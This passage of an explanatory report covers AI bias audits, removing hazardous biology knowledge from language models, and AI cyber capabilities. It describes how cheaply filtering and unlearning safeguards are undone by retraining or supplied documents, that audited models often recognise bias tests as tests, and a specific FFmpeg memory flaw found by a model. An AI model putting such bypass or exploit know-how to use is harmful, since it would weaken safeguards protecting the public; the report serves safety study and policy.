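| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The change makes the algorithm better for a hospital that wants to find sick patients, but about a quarter less useful to an insurer that only wants to find expensive ones, since the group's share of spending falls from 16.5% to 12.1%.

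The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it changed only the target, to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Both figures come from past records, not from hospitals using the new version. Doctors had corrected little of the bias on their own. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection at each score would have produced.

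To find the fault, the researchers needed access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, which outsiders seldom get. With such access, smaller samples may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the fairer target in the same kind of data from 1,024 patients.

### When the groups differ in their outcomes

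Some disparities remain even when the target is right. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

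Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could hardly have been otherwise. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR (the false-negative or miss rate) the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then

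FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group it wrongly flags, and dividing by 1 − p expresses the result as a share of those who do not reoffend.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.25 in two groups of 1,600 people. Half of group A reoffends and a fifth of group B does:

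| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 800 | 320 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 600 | 240 |
| Others flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend | 800 | 1,280 |
| False-positive rate | 18.75% | 4.7% |

People in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group, although the tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each.

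A court could equalise the false-positive rates only by letting precision or miss rates differ between the groups. Lowering group A's rate to 4.7% at the same precision would mean missing 81% of that group's reoffenders instead of 25%. Raising group B's rate to 18.75% at the same miss rate would mean wrongly flagging 240 people in that group instead of 60, so a flag would be right only half the time in group B, compared with 80% of the time in group A. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, that difference alone makes the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

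The conflict gets smaller as predictions improve. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05, the false-positive rates in the example fall to 5% and 1.25%, and a perfect predictor would have no false positives. So this disparity comes from a lack of capability, the opposite of a capability-entangled risk. But better models probably can't remove it in criminal justice, because much of what people will do over the next two years can't be predicted from any data.

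The outcome rates may also be partly wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues note that algorithms for policing predict measured crime, which also reflects how closely the police watch a group. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders in one group, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from a faulty target, as in the health care case, and better data could remove that part. The consequences of a flag can also change. Chouldechova's analysis of harm applies where a high score brings a stricter penalty, but she points out that some courts and probation services use such scores to offer help, in which case a false flag harms the person much less.

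### Hiring tests with names

Economists have long tested for discrimination by sending employers made-up job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers now test language models the same way.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models in the role of a hiring manager who answers only yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in acceptance rates. A large field experiment on American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

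Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gender bias shifted in a similar way. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training first reversed the bias and then, in some models, reduced it. This fits the results for OpenAI's models, whose gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024 and to nearly zero in 2026. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because only one model in the sample dates from 2023 and the companies don't publish enough about their training to check it.

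Larger models were not reliably less biased. Among Meta's models, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) favoured Black names by 3.01 points and one with 70 billion by 0.16, but Alibaba's model with 397 billion favoured them by 1.04. This fits the weak correlation between bias scores and capability in the 2024 study of safety tests. Greater capability can also widen disparities. Gao and colleagues cite research on American credit markets in which machine learning predicted defaults more accurately but increased disparities between racial groups, because some gained more than others from the better predictions.

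Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests for judgements in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both studies included Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model, but Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models, so the average could easily hide a one-point preference in a single model.

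The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as their names did. The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ in size. An employer who corrected only for names could therefore leave a larger, arbitrary source of unfairness.

The form of the test also affects the results. When the four candidates were identical apart from their names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness in particular. When asked later what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing the names across many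 lists, after which the models mentioned bias only 2% of the time. They found no difference using these disguised lists, and a larger sample limits any penalty in hiring to about 0.05 places. The limits for lending and triage are looser.

Results are less reassuring for other groups and on other tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 experiment in which several models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names. It also cites work on Indian names in which models more often shortlisted people from dominant castes. Developers have had many American audits to learn from, but probably far fewer audits on caste.

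### Dialect

Dialect is a less obvious signal to test than names. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared how models judged the writers of texts in African American English and in standard American English. The prompts never mentioned race. In one setting the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

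Researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The later models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. But when asked about people who wrote in African American English, the models chose adjectives more negative than those American students had used about African Americans in the 1930s. The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs than writers of standard American English and, in an invented murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Larger models were no less prejudiced about dialect. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made the direct descriptions of African Americans more positive but did not remove this prejudice.

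Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran name and dialect tests on the same 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable than writers of the same text in standard English, by 30.5 points.

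The largest dialect gap, 77 points, was for whether the text had a professional tone. A model could get that from ordinary conventions about business writing, which are themselves open to objection. The gaps in hireability and intelligence are more convincing evidence of bias, since the two texts said the same thing. Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts and inserted the dialect features systematically. Hofmann and colleagues had found that denser features bring out stronger stereotypes, so ordinary job applications may produce smaller gaps.

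The pattern extends beyond the United States and beyond hiring. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgements about housing in four varieties of English, including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias related to both race and the prestige of the variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model compares texts directly, as it might when a recruiter uses it to compare applications.

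*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes two likely causes of bias against African American English. Filters that clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, also tend to give lower scores to text in the dialect. Developers could change both. But a model still has to understand African American English to serve the people who write it, so developers have to aim for a model that recognises the dialect without drawing conclusions about the writer from it. That is harder than deleting a subject from the training data. A convincing test would compare two models that differ only in their data filters and reward models.

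### What correction costs

In the name tests, the two applicants have identical qualifications, so treating them alike discards no information about either. Correcting the bias could still make a model worse in other ways, for example at judging applicants who really do differ. These audits cannot measure that, because the applicants are invented and have no record of job performance. How much correcting bias reduces a language model's performance is therefore largely unknown, though name bias fell while models became much more capable, which suggests that the reduction is small.

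Corrections can also go too far or fail to carry over to new settings. Törnberg suggests that post-training overcorrected the most visible kind of bias, hiring by name, and left other stereotypes in place. The same models that favoured Black names for jobs rated people with those names as less self-disciplined. A short instruction such as "do not discriminate" is a weak safeguard for a firm. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that such corrections work much less well in realistic conditions than in standard tests, and recommends changing the model's internal representations instead of relying only on prompts.

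*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender and found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups, and loans to men earned less than loans to women. By that test, the algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men by charging them too little for their risk. Adding race and gender to the model would be the most direct way to correct its predictions, but American fair-lending law forbids lenders to use them.

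### Less discriminatory alternatives

American law has a test much like asking whether a harm is a by-product. A rule that mentions no group can still be unlawful if it has a *disparate impact*, meaning it disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. An employer or lender can defend the rule by showing that it serves a real business need. The challenger can then propose a *less discriminatory alternative*. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes this as a policy that reduces disparities while meeting the same business needs.

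The outcome depends on how strictly one reads "the same". According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective". Under the first wording, the health-care algorithm's new target fails if the business need is to find expensive patients, because it finds fewer of them. It passes easily if the need is to find sick patients. A looser rule might accept one point of lost accuracy for every two points of reduced disparity. In the three-target experiment, changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions lost 4.4 points of spending and raised the Black share of the group by 12.6 points, a ratio of nearly three to one. The change would pass the looser rule if one accepts that share as the measure of disparity.

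Limited data can also make it hard to show that a better algorithm exists. If two algorithms' approval rates for a group of 500 applicants differ by one percentage point, they may disagree about as few as five people, which could be chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a test for whether there is a better alternative, meaning one that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these counts. The test assumes that no such alternative exists and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. This protects firms from false alarms, but a regulator with little data will often fail to find an alternative that does exist.

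Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition is enough and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for alternatives, but judge these limits weak. If they are right, a firm can seldom claim that the search was too hard. Courts may soon have to decide such questions. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Applicants in such cases claim a right to equal treatment, and a firm cannot pay to violate that right as it might pay a tax to emit smoke.

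By the legal test, the health-care bias was mostly a by-product, since a new target removed 84% of it on past records and served the programme's purpose better. Name bias in hiring also looks removable. Newer models show little of the original bias, although some now show the opposite one, and each new release needs its own test. For dialect, it should be possible to remove the prejudice and keep the model's grasp of the language, but all 19 models failed Törnberg's hiring test. When groups have different outcome rates, no alternative can equalise their error rates at a given level of accuracy, so someone has to choose which group is exposed to which errors.

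## Hazardous biological and chemical knowledge

A virologist designing a vaccine needs to know how a virus infects cells, and someone who wanted to cause an outbreak could use some of the same facts. Researchers call such knowledge *dual-use*. Governments and AI companies worry that a language model could pass it to people who have never studied the subject and have no expert to ask.

Developers can try leaving hazardous biology out of the training text because the knowledge itself is the problem, whereas with dialect they have to remove a prejudice while keeping the knowledge behind it. In the 2024 study of safety tests, models' hazardous biological knowledge closely tracked their general capability. Several groups have since trained models from scratch without this material to test the effect.

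### Why developers can leave a subject out

A model learns specialised facts from the few documents that contain them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) searched a large training collection for biology related to weapons. A list of technical terms flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the collection. A second program then read the flagged documents and discarded those it rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, which made up 0.94% of that part. Grammar and common sense, by contrast, appear in almost every kind of text, so no filter could remove them and leave a working model.

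Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against hazardous knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts are precise and come from a small set of documents.

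The main public experiments tested biology, so they apply to chemistry only by analogy. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* mentions earlier work in which the company also filtered out text about chemical weapons.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) separates the remaining documents that are hazardous from those that only mention a word such as "pathogen". Advice to cover your mouth when you cough, for example, would pass the filter.

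The strong version of the filter discards every flagged document without using the classifier. It removes 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that gives more weight to specialist text. A weaker version uses the classifier in the final phase and removes 4.96% of the documents there.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the text and the others on filtered text. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. Using both filtering stages throughout added 0.83% to the training compute.

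O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, which cover harmless facts close to dangerous ones. A model can get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by chance, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

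| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge exam (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong: term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak: classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

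On the harder version, the strong filter reduced the score to chance. On multiple choice, it removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, though some of the remaining lead may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. The average on general tests hardly changed. Scores on one of the four tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, ranged from 47% to 54% across the models for no obvious reason related to biology, so a half-point difference in the average is probably noise.

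The unfiltered model was weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. Filtering therefore had only a modest amount of hazardous knowledge to prevent the model from learning.

### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could relearn the removed knowledge by training them further on scientific papers about it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

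Computing power is a small obstacle at this scale. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text and the skill to use it could undo the filter for less than $100. Getting the text is probably harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions, which are a harmless stand-in for hazardous material, cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering should therefore stop more amateurs than well-funded groups.

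Maiwald and colleagues found less protection in specialised biological models. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as other language models learn from text, and developers usually release them openly. The developers of ESM3-open, one such model, left many viral proteins out of its training data as a safeguard. To test this safeguard, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

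Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins. The rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124, while its results for other proteins stayed about the same. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. Catalogues that label viral proteins make this kind of filter accurate, but also make the missing data easy to find.

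Besides filtering out unwanted text, a developer can train a model to predict it poorly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically added steps that pushed them away from predicting the unwanted text correctly. It used medical research papers as a harmless stand-in. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model on such papers as one trained with filtering alone. Nobody has yet shown that this works at the scale of the largest commercial models.

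### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before training, and training a large model again is very expensive. Unlearning costs much less because it starts from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal signals when a chosen subject comes up. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on an unaltered model, but it quickly stopped working under further training, even on encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons.

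Even without further training, unlearning can be less complete than it looks. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a small language model unlearn 25 facts about the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. They then asked the model about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event), and indirectly (without naming the event).

One method they tested, RMU, was published together with WMDP. After RMU, the model revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly, but 100% across all three kinds of question combined. It also lost related knowledge. Its score on other questions about the shuttle, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight, fell from 44% to zero.

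Most methods did better with training examples that separated what to forget from what to keep more precisely. With these examples, the researchers' own method removed all 25 facts and lowered the score on other knowledge only from 51.1% to 50.5%. RMU still failed. It is much easier to separate facts about a single accident from other knowledge than to do the same for a branch of biology, where harmless and hazardous facts are closely connected.

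### GRAM: removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A company that wanted to offer virology to a vetted laboratory but not to the public would have to train two models. With four sensitive fields, each either included or filtered out, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible versions.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set out to produce all 16 from one training run. The work was done mainly at the firm AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), works as follows:

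1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive field.
2. When the training text is general, the main network learns from it as usual. Now and then a random module is switched on as well, so that the main network works with or without the modules.
3. When the text is about virology, the main network and the virology module predict it together. Each update changes the module, but in the main experiment it changes the main network only about half the time.
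4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module or leaves it in place, depending on who will use the model.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four fields. The fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that served as an example of specialised code.

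Roland and colleagues scored the models by how well they predicted the next token. Loss, the usual measure of prediction error, falls more and more slowly during training, so they converted it into a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = training the full model needed to reach the same loss ÷ training in its whole run

Suppose the full model's loss on virology text is 2.10 halfway through training and 2.00 at the end. If another model has a loss of 2.10 on the same text, its compute ratio is 0.5. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for general text and the fields a user is allowed to access, and 0 for the other fields.

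GRAM came close to five separately filtered models on all three counts and used a fifth of the compute needed to train them. A simpler method, which trains small add-ons for a filtered model, did about as well in the main test. It got worse when several add-ons were active at once, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined without loss.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the text unlabelled, its compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, because a filter lets unlabelled virology through as general text. Real training collections are rarely well labelled, so this may be GRAM's most useful property. A ratio of 0.60 still means that the model predicted text in the removed fields as well as the full model did after 60% of its training. Much of that ability probably comes from a general command of scientific English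 rather than knowledge of the field.

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind full models of the same size on removed fields. But the researchers ran each size from 2 billion upwards only once, and the 5-billion result for the retained field was inconsistent with the others, a discrepancy they attribute to their training settings.

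The evidence that GRAM resists retraining is weaker than the evidence for Deep Ignorance. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about 0.5 million tokens per field, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the missing ability. They also tested models that had not been through post-training, and post-training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Because they measured only next-token prediction, their results don't show how well the models would answer a biologist's questions.

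Anthropic has not tested GRAM at the scale of its largest models or used it in any Claude model, and says it may never do so. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

GRAM combines removal and gating. Users who receive the model without its virology module can't switch the module back on with a prompt, because their version largely lacks virology ability. But a provider that also serves vetted laboratories has to keep the complete model, and a thief who copied it would get the virology module too.

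### What legitimate biology loses

General test scores understate how much biologists lose. O'Brien and colleagues measured ordinary biology with high-school and college questions and found only a small effect. They left virology and medical genetics out of that score because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A large loss in those two subjects would barely change the exam's overall average.

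The strong filter also removes a lot of harmless text. Nearly 90% of the pretraining documents it removed would have passed the classifier at the 50% threshold. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than miss hazardous text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only articles classed as biology, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The strict filter left less biology in the model, but also less of the neighbouring sciences. Confining biology to chosen parameters and then erasing those parameters, an approach related to GRAM, gave a better trade-off than either filter.

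Blocking a subject by its vocabulary can also harm unrelated skills. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) suppressed the tokens in the names of well-known algorithms. On average, four models lost 3.7 percentage points on a programming test and 6.0 on a mathematics test, probably because the same tokens occur in ordinary reasoning. The method was crude, and these losses are weak evidence about the effects of filtering, but they are a reason to be cautious about easier substitutes for it.

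Some loss of useful knowledge may be unavoidable, because an attacker can combine harmless facts for a harmful purpose. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that making a model unlearn such facts could seriously affect its beneficial uses. Removing this knowledge therefore suits a general assistant much better than a research tool.

### Supplying or rebuilding what is missing

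A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. Many assistants can search the web, so this weakness matters most where the hazardous information is easy to find.

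A commenter on a post about GRAM asked whether removing knowledge from models would still be useful once models could learn continually and work out what was missing. Roland and colleagues replied that it would, because a user who had to supply a great deal of virology would need more compute, and the company running the model could notice what the user was doing. That monitoring isn't possible when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

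The best measurement of how much removed knowledge larger models recover on their own comes from protein models. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, although the estimate is imprecise (13% to 60%). General knowledge of proteins therefore partly carries over to viruses. Roland and colleagues similarly found that larger models trained with GRAM did better on removed topics than smaller ones, although they fell further behind a full model of the same size.

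Neither experiment used a model that reasons at length before answering. Such a model might work out more of the missing subject from basic biology and chemistry, which developers have no obvious way to remove without ruining the model for students and doctors.

### Knowledge and laboratory skill

WMDP questions measure what a model can recall, but making a biological agent also takes skill with cells, equipment and materials that behave unpredictably. Researchers can only find out whether models help beginners in practice by testing them with beginners.

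Language models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

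The effect was much smaller in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

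Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, so the models made no detectable difference. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, success was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

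The trial was too small to settle the matter and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic material and reagents to choose, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the model group never showed a model a photograph of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse.

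If models with their hazardous knowledge intact barely helped beginners to finish, removing that knowledge would have prevented little harm by beginners in 2025. The effect could be larger now, because models have improved since the trial and people have probably become better at using them. It could also be larger for trained biologists, whom the trial did not include. They can spot wrong answers and already have the laboratory skills, so missing knowledge may be a greater obstacle for them than for beginners. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the work harder for anyone.

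Hazardous biological knowledge is therefore a mixed case. Developers can remove much of a model's specialised recall with almost no loss of general ability, but the model becomes noticeably worse at virology and neighbouring fields. There is good evidence for this in models of a few billion parameters, but none for the largest models. Removal withstands ordinary questions and light retraining, but someone who has the right documents can get around it. The abilities to read a paper and reason about biology come with general capability, so a provider can only limit their misuse by gating. It is still uncertain how much harm either measure prevents, because no one has repeated the laboratory trial with current models or with skilled users.

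## Finding and exploiting software flaws

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner never intended, such as crash, leak data or run a stranger's commands. An *exploit* is the input or code that takes advantage of the mistake. Hazardous biology is largely knowledge that someone has written down, so developers can look for the documents and leave them out of training. A vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet, called a *zero-day*, is not in any document, so a model can find it only by reading the code and working out what it will do. GRAM's cybersecurity module could remove much of what a model learns from text about security, but probably not a skill it also learns from ordinary code.

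### What repair and attack have in common

FFmpeg, a program used by nearly every large video service, contained one such flaw for 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block. The number 65,535 in the table means "no owner", but nothing limits how many slices a frame can have. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them has the number 65,535. The program then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its own memory.

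Understanding this lets a programmer limit the number of slices, but it also lets an attacker build the frame. For both, most of the work is noticing that the two numbers can collide.

After that, the attacker usually has more left to do than the programmer. A flaw that crashes a program doesn't necessarily let an attacker break in, and Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to use that way. Modern software has several layers of protection, so an attacker often has to combine several flaws to get through. Finding flaws and exploiting them are therefore partly separate skills, and attackers depend more on exploiting. Defenders also write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing.

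### Where Mythos Preview's ability came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

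Outsiders cannot check the explanation, because Anthropic does not publish its training data. "Not explicitly" also does not rule out programming exercises that happened to involve security. The results for later models fit the explanation, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company did not deliberately train that model on cybersecurity tasks either, and Quartz (2026) reports the same of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Yet Opus 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at attacking software.

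Anthropic ran the tests below with its safeguards switched off. The first test, which supplies the first two columns of results, requires a model to find a new flaw in a fully patched open-source program (one whose code anyone can read). The Firefox test starts from known crashes and allows 250 attempts. ExploitBench starts from known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and allows 410 attempts. The Mythos 5.1 figures come from that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

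| Model | Targets in which it found a flaw | Targets it took over completely | Working Firefox exploits | Full exploits on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 (8.8%) | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 (52.4%) | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 (88.4%) | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 (98.0%) | 222 |

Opus 5 and the two Mythos models find flaws about equally well, perhaps because they are near the limit of what this test can measure, but they differ greatly in how often they can exploit those flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, especially by combining partial exploits into a complete attack.

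### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced models can carry out a whole cyberattack. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By July, an early version of Opus 5 had succeeded in 8 of 10, according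 to AISI results republished by Anthropic.

These networks are easier to attack than most real ones. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, and nobody responds to the alarms it sets off. Another simulated network adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July, although Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23. AISI judges that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside them. Many small companies probably have weak security, but these tests don't show how the model would do against a bank with a security team on duty.

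AISI also tracks *time horizons*. It estimates how long each of its shorter cyber tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

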